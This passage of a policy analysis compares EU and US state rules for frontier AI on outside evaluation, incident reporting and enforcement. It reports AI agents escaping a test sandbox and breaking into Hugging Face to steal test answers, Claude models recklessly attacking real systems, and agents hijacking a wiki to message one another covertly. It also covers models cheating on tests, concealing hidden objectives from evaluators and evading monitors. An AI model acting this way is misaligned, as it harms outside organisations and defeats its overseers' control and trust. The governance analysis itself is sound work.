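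Under the Code, the company also may not retaliate against evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings, whether by legal means, such as suing them, or technical ones, such as closing their accounts. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service without permission, misuse users' confidential data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

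That procedure may not let the company delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. A flaw that lets anyone extract weapons advice might justify a longer delay.

The protections for evaluators who test before release are less detailed. The Code lets them keep control over publishing their findings, but it doesn't limit how long a company can delay publication.

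### What US states require

SB 53 mentions third parties in two places. A large developer's framework must describe its approach to using them to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and its transparency report must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" (California Legislature). A developer could comply with both provisions by writing that it had considered outside testing and decided against it, then reporting that no third parties had taken part.

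The statute doesn't define a third party or specify what access, time or qualifications outside evaluators need. A consultancy friendly to the company that spent two days with the public version of a model would probably count. The ban on misleading statements would prevent the company from presenting this as a thorough independent evaluation, but readers might not be able to tell from a short summary how thorough it was. The law does remove one possible obstacle to early testing, because giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it and so doesn't trigger the duty to publish a transparency report.

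An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required developers to undergo annual third-party audits of compliance with their own safety protocols. According to a 2025 California Assembly bill analysis, the audits would have started in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped the requirement before the bill became law. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

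New York has no audit requirement either. Illinois will require one from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the law firm Skadden. The audit covers the developer's compliance and internal controls, and the auditor must explain each departure from the law and recommend improvements. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the report.

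Illinois also lets developers comply by meeting a designated federal standard, but only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's (Davis Wright Tremaine).

| Rule | What outsiders examine | Is it compulsory? | Who receives the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, before release | The model, for each systemic risk | Yes, with two exceptions | The AI Office, through the Model Report |
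| EU Code, after release | The model on the market | The company must offer access, unless the model is similarly safe or safer | Anyone, if the evaluators publish |
| California and New York | Whatever the developer chooses | No | The public, through the developer's own documents |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer's compliance and internal controls | Yes, every year | State officials, and the public in redacted form |

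The Illinois audit and the EU evaluations could reach opposite conclusions about the same company. An auditor might confirm that a company had fully followed its framework, while an outside laboratory found that its model could plan an attack on a hospital network. Illinois also goes further than the Code by requiring an outside audit. The Code mentions outside assurance of a company's risk management only "as appropriate", and it requires regular outside security reviews, as appropriate, only if the company lacks the expertise itself.

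It is unclear who will carry out the Illinois audits. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) write in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes "a profession that does not exist". Accountants know how to audit, and AI researchers know how to test a model, but the law requires both skills. California's SB 813 may help, since the state is to certify independent verifiers by 2028 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*).

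The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, recommends strengthening California's "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and building a robust system for verifying companies' claims. The contributors' later jobs show how small the field is. Since working on the report, one author has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives developers' incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. Rules against financial conflicts can't fully separate evaluators from developers if both recruit from the same few hundred people.

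California may soon require outside safety audits. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reported in December on the proposed Assure Act, which would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models. If it passed, California could go from no compulsory outside checks to stricter ones than Illinois has.

### Outside testing in practice

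Most outside testing so far has depended on what developers were willing to allow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best third-party assessments lack features standard in more established industries, such as independent auditors' extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous verification that would work even if someone were trying to deceive the auditor. Under such a scale, developers that reported "third-party testing" would have to disclose how much that testing could have found.

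Seth and Sankarapu (2026) report in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that the UK's AI Security Institute and three research groups, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI, test models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. These agreements have expanded, but they mostly let outsiders see how a model behaves, not how it works inside. The testers are largely based in the US and UK, so relying on them more could concentrate testing in a few English-speaking organisations.

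METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of tokens (the units of text by which developers charge for their models), and OpenAI paid for the credits, as Stan reported. Few university groups could afford that, so the Code's requirement of free access is important. But the investigator then depends on the company under investigation for its main tool. Free credits probably threaten independence less than a fee, because the evaluator can't spend them on salaries, but a company could still end an awkward inquiry by refusing to provide more.

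### What behavioural tests can't show

Better access would not solve every problem. Seth and Sankarapu argue in the same paper that AI laws increasingly rely on evidence that can't support the claims made from it. Behavioural tests, which examine what a model does, can show that it has a dangerous ability but not that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals its objective during testing produces the same record as a model that never had one.

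Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model would always recognise a test and behave well, a clean result leaves the chance at 10%, however many tests they run. If the tests would expose the objective 60% of the time and never flag a model without one, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4%. The value of a clean result therefore depends on how often the tests would catch a deceptive model, which is very hard to estimate.

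Seth and Sankarapu review 21 laws, agreements and other governance instruments, comparing the access each one's evidence assumes with the access independent verifiers actually get. They judge that verifiers can't close the gap under SB 53 with the access now in wide use. They think the gap under Article 55 of the AI Act could partly close if companies gave outsiders structured access to their models.

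They propose adding evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical test that looks for patterns in the model's internal activity, such as those associated with deception. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Evaluators would also switch off or alter parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changed, and compare the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would repeat the work in a secure computing environment and publish the result even if the developer's claim failed.

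Probes have impressive detection figures, but most of their alarms could still be false. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe that caught 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones would correctly flag 95 answers out of 100,000 and wrongly flag 999. Only about 9% of its alarms would be genuine. A probe that works on deception staged by researchers may also miss deception that a more capable model develops by itself.

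Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that research on models' internal workings isn't mature enough to close the gap. Probes and small-scale versions of the other tests are feasible on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but the full method isn't yet feasible on models with more than 405 billion, the size they associate with the frontier. Because the laws mainly cover these larger models, Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot rather than a legal requirement. They also accept that their proposal could replace one kind of weak assurance with another that looks more scientific, but they argue that agreement between three different methods is harder to fake than a good result on one.

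They would change their minds if their own three methods turned out no better than well-designed behavioural tests, or if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release by testing behaviour alone. Researchers can study this by training models to have hidden objectives and asking testers to find them. In one such exercise, teams with tools for examining a model's internals did much better than a team without access to the data. The difference in data access may explain part of that result, so it isn't clear how much the tools contributed.

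The laws are also less demanding than the paper's title suggests. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its assessments and publish summaries, not to prove that its model lacks hidden objectives. The Code requires a company to determine that the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for what its tests might have missed. A company can sometimes do this without knowing the model's aims, by limiting what the model could do if those aims were bad. For example, it might run the model in an isolated environment and require human approval for dangerous actions. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such controls are useful but think they answer a different question, since they reduce the risk only while they work.

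They are also wrong that California's SB 53 dropped the civil penalties in SB 1047, the vetoed 2024 bill. SB 53 has its own, which the attorney general enforces. They are right that the final law does not require a third-party check.

The Code already provides some of the access that Seth and Sankarapu want. Evaluators who test a model before release should get its internal activations, which a linear probe needs, "as appropriate". The company's methods must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers. Measure 3.5 doesn't mention activations for evaluators who work on the model after release. If the AI Office decided that access to activations was appropriate whenever a company relied on its model having no hidden aims, outside evaluators could start trying methods such as linear probes on commercial models without a change to the Code.

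## Reporting serious incidents

Developers can't find every danger before release, so the EU and California both require them to tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong. Signatories of the Code must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office within two to 15 days and update their reports until they have resolved the incident. California's SB 53 requires one short report of a "critical safety incident", normally within 15 days. It covers far fewer events than the Code does.

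In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California officials said their law didn't require a report of the incident. Lawyers disagree about whether EU law did.

### The EU's deadlines

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets four deadlines for these reports.

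| What the model led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved, even indirectly. If a ransomware gang broke into a hospital's network using software partly written by Company A's model, Company A would have to report the attack after learning of the connection. The deadline is shorter for a breach than for a death, probably because the intruders may still be inside the network.

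The initial report must contain the following, as far as the company knows it:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
- which model was involved
- what material exists that shows the model's part in it
- what the company has done or intends to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

Later reports add a root-cause analysis, which covers the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. They also describe any related patterns the company has noticed, such as a series of near misses. The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

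Suppose Company A learns on 1 March that its model was involved in a serious breach. Its initial report is due by 6 March, and its updates by 3 April and 1 May. If it resolves the incident on 10 May, the final report is due by 9 July. Company A partly controls the final deadline, because the Code treats an incident as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to reduce the risk. But the company must send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, so the AI Office would notice if that took a long time.

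Both the Code and the Commission's reporting template make clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm network act legal writes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the template shows providers concretely what the Act expects of them. Companies must keep their records of an incident for at least five years.

The AI Office can easily check whether a report is on time and complete, but it's much harder to find incidents that nobody reports. The Code requires companies to look for them in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell customers and other outsiders how to report them directly. But a company can still miss what its own models are doing. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another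 in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this before the AI Office did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. It also filed a report with the Commission, which wouldn't disclose the date it received the report. The date matters because Reuters had found that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company said anything publicly.

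### Four kinds of incident in California

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

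If someone stole a copy of the weights of Company A's best model, Company A would therefore have five days to report the theft under the Code, but it would not have to report it to California unless somebody was hurt as a result.

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report gives the date, a short and plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend its report if it learns more. From 2027, the office will publish an anonymised summary of the incidents each year.

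New York's deadline is 72 hours, but according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. A shorter deadline makes little difference for an event that doesn't meet the definition. The New York and Illinois laws were not in force in July 2026, so only California's could have applied.

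California's rule is broader than the EU's in one respect, because a frontier model counts whether or not its developer has released it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products and put the models in an environment without internet access. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers, apparently without anyone telling them to.

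Hugging Face said the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several of the credentials its services use. It alerted the authorities before anyone had established that the agents were OpenAI's, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems |
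| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three companies' systems during tests |
| 31 July | Commission officials said that both companies had informed them before going public |
| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers began |

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高 (2026), for the Chinese business outlet Yicai). But Commission officials told reporters that the two companies had informed them "bilaterally" beforehand and would send more information (Foo (2026), for Reuters).

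Both accounts may be true. Benifei sits in the Parliament, so he may have learned from the blog post what the Commission already knew. If he meant that the Commission found out that way, its officials contradict him, and they were in a better position to know. Their account doesn't make clear whether OpenAI told the Commission before 16 July, when Hugging Face made the break-in public, or between then and OpenAI's own announcement five days later.

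Neither OpenAI nor the Commission appears to have published the date or contents of that first message, so outsiders can't tell whether it met the Code's standards. If OpenAI realised on 18 July that its models were involved, for example, a full initial report would have been due by 23 July. A phone call on 20 July would have met that deadline but might not have covered the seven items.

### Whether the EU required a report

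Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The uncertainty comes from the Act's definition of a serious incident and its treatment of models that aren't yet on the market.

The Code has no definition of a serious incident. Under its glossary, the definitions in Article 3 of the Act prevail, and Article 3 lists these outcomes:

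- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach, but such breaches aren't on the list. A company could argue that the deadline applies only to breaches that also lead to a listed outcome. The AI Office could reply that the Code requires an interpretation that serves its purpose, and that a deadline for cyberattacks makes little sense if it doesn't cover most of them.

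On the narrow interpretation, the Hugging Face case depends on what was in the datasets. If they contained personal data, the break-in might have infringed EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. If they contained only test questions, OpenAI could argue that nobody had suffered serious harm. The credentials may matter more for what the agents could have done with them than for any actual damage.

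Official guidance doesn't settle this. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act, and not the reporting duty for general-purpose models. When OpenAI didn't file a formal report on a different security incident, RubyGems, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* noted that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be to require a report.

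The Act may not apply to the model at all, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Anselm Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the Centre for European Policy, that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules for this reason. The Next Web also writes that the duties in Article 55 apply only once a model is on the market, and that OpenAI blamed the break-in chiefly on an internal research model it never released.

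The best answer to that argument is that the second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, may already have been on the market, as Arnold and Llerena suggest by describing only one of the two as unreleased. If so, a model that Article 55 undoubtedly covered had taken part in the attack, and OpenAI couldn't rely on the exemption for the whole event. However, MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, refers to "unreleased models" in the plural. If the duty to report did depend on GPT-5.6 Sol, it arose only by chance, because OpenAI could have run the same test with only its internal model, and Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in.

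The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary test outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather data about a system in its intended use. An accident doesn't fit that definition well. But laboratory work is presumably exempt because it doesn't affect anyone outside the laboratory, and this test did.

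The Code supports the case for reporting. Commitment 9 covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release, so OpenAI, as a signatory, had promised to report incidents involving models still in testing. But the Code is a way of showing compliance with the Act, so if Article 2(8) removes the legal duty to report, the AI Office would struggle to punish a signatory for breaking that promise.

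The argument for a duty to report in July looks reasonable but far from certain. OpenAI told the Commission anyway. A company that wanted to avoid reporting an incident involving only unreleased models and no obvious damage would have two plausible legal arguments.

The Commission's later inquiries may clarify the exemption. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports, citing Euronews, that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected organisations based in the EU. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported, citing Bloomberg's sources, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, though publicly it said only that it was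 assessing the companies' replies. The investigations could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. That would avoid the argument about what counts as a serious incident, but the companies could still rely on the research exemption.

### Why California received no report

California officials said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm that didn't occur here. Nobody was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

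That leaves the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena go through its elements:

- **Deception.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and it wasn't publicly known in July whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **Outside a test for this behaviour.** The evaluation measured hacking ability on a set task. It wasn't designed to elicit an attack on a real company, so this element is arguably met.
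- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, because the break-in caused limited loss and was a long way from mass casualties.

The third point is open to challenge. SB 53 lists an unsupervised cyberattack among the causes of catastrophic risk, and a model that attacks a company without instructions is presumably more likely to cause a large one. But a developer could reply that earlier tests had already shown the model could hack, so the incident demonstrated nothing new. SB 53 doesn't specify how much the risk must increase or who has to demonstrate it.

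The law also requires a developer to determine early whether an incident meets its definition. If OpenAI discovered the incident no later than 21 July, any report was due by 5 August. METR published the findings of its investigation three weeks later, on 26 August. Arnold and Llerena object that the definition requires a developer to already have the information that a report is meant to produce. Even if OpenAI had filed a report, it would have had to give the state little more than a date and a brief description.

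State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, Pho reports. SB 1047 would have come closer to covering the Hugging Face incident. It would have required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, including autonomous model actions that no user requested and critical failures of technical controls. The incident seems to fit both descriptions, and SB 1047 didn't require an injury.

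But the vetoed bill, SB 1047, also covered an incident only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have made much the same argument about risk as under SB 53, though it would have had one less element to dispute because SB 1047 didn't require deception.

### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's models, by contrast, didn't have to escape, because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests after being told that they were in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

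The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July are easier to exclude under SB 53 than the Hugging Face incident. They caused no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses, and if the models weren't hiding anything, the deception category doesn't apply either. California's definition might cover a deceptive model that attacks nobody, even though it excludes a reckless one that openly attacks three companies.

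Under the Code, each break-in appears to count as a cyberattack, which must be reported within five days. Anthropic could have combined similar incidents in one report if it met the deadline for the first. It is again unclear whether the break-ins meet the Act's definition, because unauthorised access isn't itself one of the four outcomes.

The research exemption may be harder for Anthropic to use because the misconfiguration made its tests run in the real world, although the company hadn't planned to test its models on real companies. The exemption would be weaker still if a Claude model already on the market was involved, as GPT-5.6 Sol was in OpenAI's case. As with Hugging Face, then, a duty to report is debatable in the EU and almost certainly doesn't exist in California.

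The German wiki is a harder case for both.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three break-ins | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm on the Code's list? | Yes, a cyberattack | Yes, cyberattacks | Unclear, because nobody has shown any damage |
| Is it a serious incident under the AI Act? | Arguable | Arguable | Doubtful |
| Does the research exemption apply? | Perhaps to the unreleased model | Perhaps, but the tests ran on real systems | Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said |
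| Is it reportable under SB 53? | No, according to the state | Almost certainly not | Probably not, unless the agents were deliberately evading OpenAI's monitoring |
| What did the company tell the EU? | It informed the Commission before going public | It informed the Commission before going public | It filed an incident report |

OpenAI filed a formal report on the wiki, where the legal duty looks weakest, but had not filed one on RubyGems when Euractiv asked. The Commission knew about RubyGems and was in contact with the company. Companies seem to be deciding case by case whether to report, and the AI Office has been willing to discuss incidents whether or not a formal report was due. A company that ignored a clear duty would risk a fine.

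### Proposals to change the rules

On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to call for changes to SB 53, asking California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, so that models couldn't get around a company's internal controls (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

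This definition would clearly cover the Hugging Face incident, and probably Anthropic's break-ins. The word "could" might also bring in failed attempts. The definition would still exclude the German wiki incident, where the agents stole nothing, and a model that sabotaged its own developer's monitoring without affecting another company. The request for monitoring is arguably more important than the definition, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

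The proposal addresses only part of the problem with SB 53. The law already applies to unreleased models, and its report form includes a question about internal use. The state received no report mainly because an incident must involve serious injury, enormous damage or deception to be reportable. Adding the words "training and evaluation" would leave those conditions in place, but a new category without them would fix this.

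None of OpenAI's amendments appears to have become law by early December 2026. OpenAI requested them ten days before California's legislative session ended on 31 August, which left little time to pass them. The proposed Assure Act, which would also apply to models in development, could address some of the same issues if it passed.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) goes much further and makes recommendations for both the US states and the EU. It would make developers report near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, which the EU rules don't, and specify which data developers must preserve. It also recommends more reliable ways to trace agents to their developers. A victim that doesn't know whose model attacked it can't ask the developer to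 stop it, and five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's.

The Code already requires a signatory to consider near misses when it assesses its risks and its framework, and to include in its reports any that are connected to a serious incident. It doesn't have to report other near misses. If OpenAI's agents had escaped the test environment but failed to get into Hugging Face, the AI Office might have learned of it only later, through an updated framework or Model Report, if at all.

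A duty to report every near miss could produce more reports than anyone could read. Arnold and Llerena note that METR found models routinely trying to cheat on its hardest tests. If a company ran 100,000 tests a month and a model tried to break out in one of every thousand, the company would have to write 100 reports a month, most of them about failed attempts. Companies might also test less, since they would have nothing to report if they didn't look for dangerous behaviour. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise minor events in periodic reports, while keeping the rapid deadlines for the most severe ones. They also want regulators to be able to adjust the definitions as they learn which events matter.

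EU lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to update the Act to cover risks from models in testing, MLex reports. Removing or narrowing the research exemption would require new legislation. The Commission could deal with the other gap sooner by issuing guidance on serious incidents involving general-purpose models and stating whether a cyberattack counts when the only known harm is unauthorised access.

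## Checking and enforcing compliance

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand a developer's documents, test its models, have them taken off the market and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. By early December it had sent several rounds of questions but hadn't fined anyone. California relies on its attorney general, who can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. No state agency has inspection powers like the Commission's.

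### The Commission's four powers

Four articles of the AI Act contain the main powers over providers of general-purpose models.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request the documents the Act requires, and any other information it needs to assess compliance | The request must give its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access through an API (a connection that lets software query the model) or by other means, including source code | The documents weren't enough, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk at EU level |
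| 93 | Request that a company comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | To request risk reduction, an evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" |
| 101 | Fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach was intentional or negligent, and the company has had a chance to respond |

In the earlier example, Company A's model scored 42% on the company's own hacking tests and 55% on an outside laboratory's. The AI Office could ask for the raw test records to find out why the scores differed. If the records didn't explain the gap, it could consult the AI Board and test the model itself. If its testers got 60% and found a serious risk, the Commission could ask Company A to limit the hacking features to vetted customers or to withdraw the model. If Company A offered to make the change, the Commission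 could make the offer legally binding and close the case. If Company A ignored the request, the Commission could fine it.

Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but oddly doesn't mention Article 55, which sets the duties on systemic risk. To enforce those duties, the Commission would have to evaluate the model first, use its power to restrict or withdraw the model, or fine the company for the breach. A developer might therefore find it easier to resist a request to improve a poor risk assessment than a request to supply missing documentation.

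The Commission adopted procedural rules on 20 July, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). They cover the technical means by which companies must give access to their models, the selection of independent experts to run evaluations, companies' right to comment on preliminary findings, and limitation periods (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). The rules make it harder for a company to stall an evaluation by disputing what "access" means, but they also give it more procedural grounds for appeal.

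### Older models and the 2026 amendments

Article 111 of the Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring a model into compliance if they placed it on the market before 2 August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, qualifies for the extra time. OpenAI's GPT-5 does not, because it came out five days after the cutoff. The extra time applies to individual models, so a company can't use it for new ones. It should matter little for the most serious risks, because the most capable models on the market were all released after the cutoff.

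The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). It did not delay the Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models, which began on the original date, and the August 2027 deadline for older models appears to be unchanged.

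### What a breach could cost

A company with €20 billion in turnover faces a maximum EU fine of €600 million. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and this maximum is the same regardless of the developer's size. The table applies both rules to the two hypothetical companies and a bigger one, treating one dollar as equal to one euro.

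| Annual revenue | Maximum EU fine | Maximum SB 53 penalty per violation | SB 53 violations needed to match the EU fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million (Company B) | 15 million | None | Not applicable |
| 2 billion (Company A) | 60 million | 1 million | 60 |
| 20 billion | 600 million | 1 million | 600 |

Company B's maximum fine is €15 million, or 7.5% of its revenue, because the Act applies the higher of that fixed amount and 3% of revenue, which would be only €6 million. It would pay nothing in California even if it trained a model large enough to make it a frontier developer, because SB 53's penalty section covers only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish transparency reports and report incidents, but they face no civil penalty under that section if they don't.

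These are maximum fines, and a company will also consider how likely it is to pay. If it saw a one-in-1,000 chance of the maximum €600 million fine, its expected cost would be €600,000, less than a $1 million penalty it was sure to pay in California. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the company made under the Code, so signatories may receive a lower fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

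Fines in similar cases have taken years. The Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2023 and first fined it two years later. A company that releases several models a year could have withdrawn the offending model by then. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is therefore probably a more serious threat than a fine, although the Commission has not used it yet.

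### Questions to developers

The European Commission says that before August it had been receiving information from providers of the most advanced models for a year and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests, under the heading "Simple request for information".

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, wouldn't name the recipients. She told Euractiv that they included some developers of the most advanced models but not every provider, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some providers (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral didn't immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they were among the recipients.

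Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Virkkunen described four subjects:

- how companies protect their models, both digitally and physically, from theft by people or by AI
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

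These subjects overlap with the parts of the Code that give companies the most discretion. For instance, the Code requires access for "an adequate number" of evaluators. The AI Office could learn from the answers how many evaluators several companies consider adequate, and would then have some evidence for objecting to the lowest number.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Anyone can check whether a summary has been published, so the office could see that breach from the outside.

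Reports differ on when a company can be fined for not answering an information request. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), refusing a request is enough for a fine. Euractiv describes an extra step, in which the Commission repeats the request and can fine the company if it still doesn't answer. Euractiv's account fits the word "simple" in the title, since EU regulators often send a simple request before a binding one.

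By late November, the Commission had followed up on its October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. It asked both companies how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Commission is reportedly preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc. Four months after its powers began, it had made no formal finding against any provider of a general-purpose model and had issued no fines.

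That isn't surprising for a new regulator, but some people expected more urgency. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French AI risk management organisation, said the first three to six months were likely to "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Her group had helped organise a letter urging the Commission to use its powers with confidence.

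The Commission also has a political reason for caution. Soares reports that President Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Most companies with the most advanced models are American, so any large fine under the AI Act will probably get a similar response.

### Thirty-six people

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures: 38 people in the AI safety team, 34 in regulation and compliance, and 145 in the whole office.

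As a rough calculation, suppose ten companies each release four models a year in the systemic-risk class, and the AI Office wants to repeat the tests for the four compulsory risks. If it assigns three people to each risk for the Code's usual 20 business days, one model would take 240 working days, a little more than one person works in a year. All 40 models would take about 44 person-years, which is more than the unit's 36 people could provide, and that excludes the time needed to read Model Reports.

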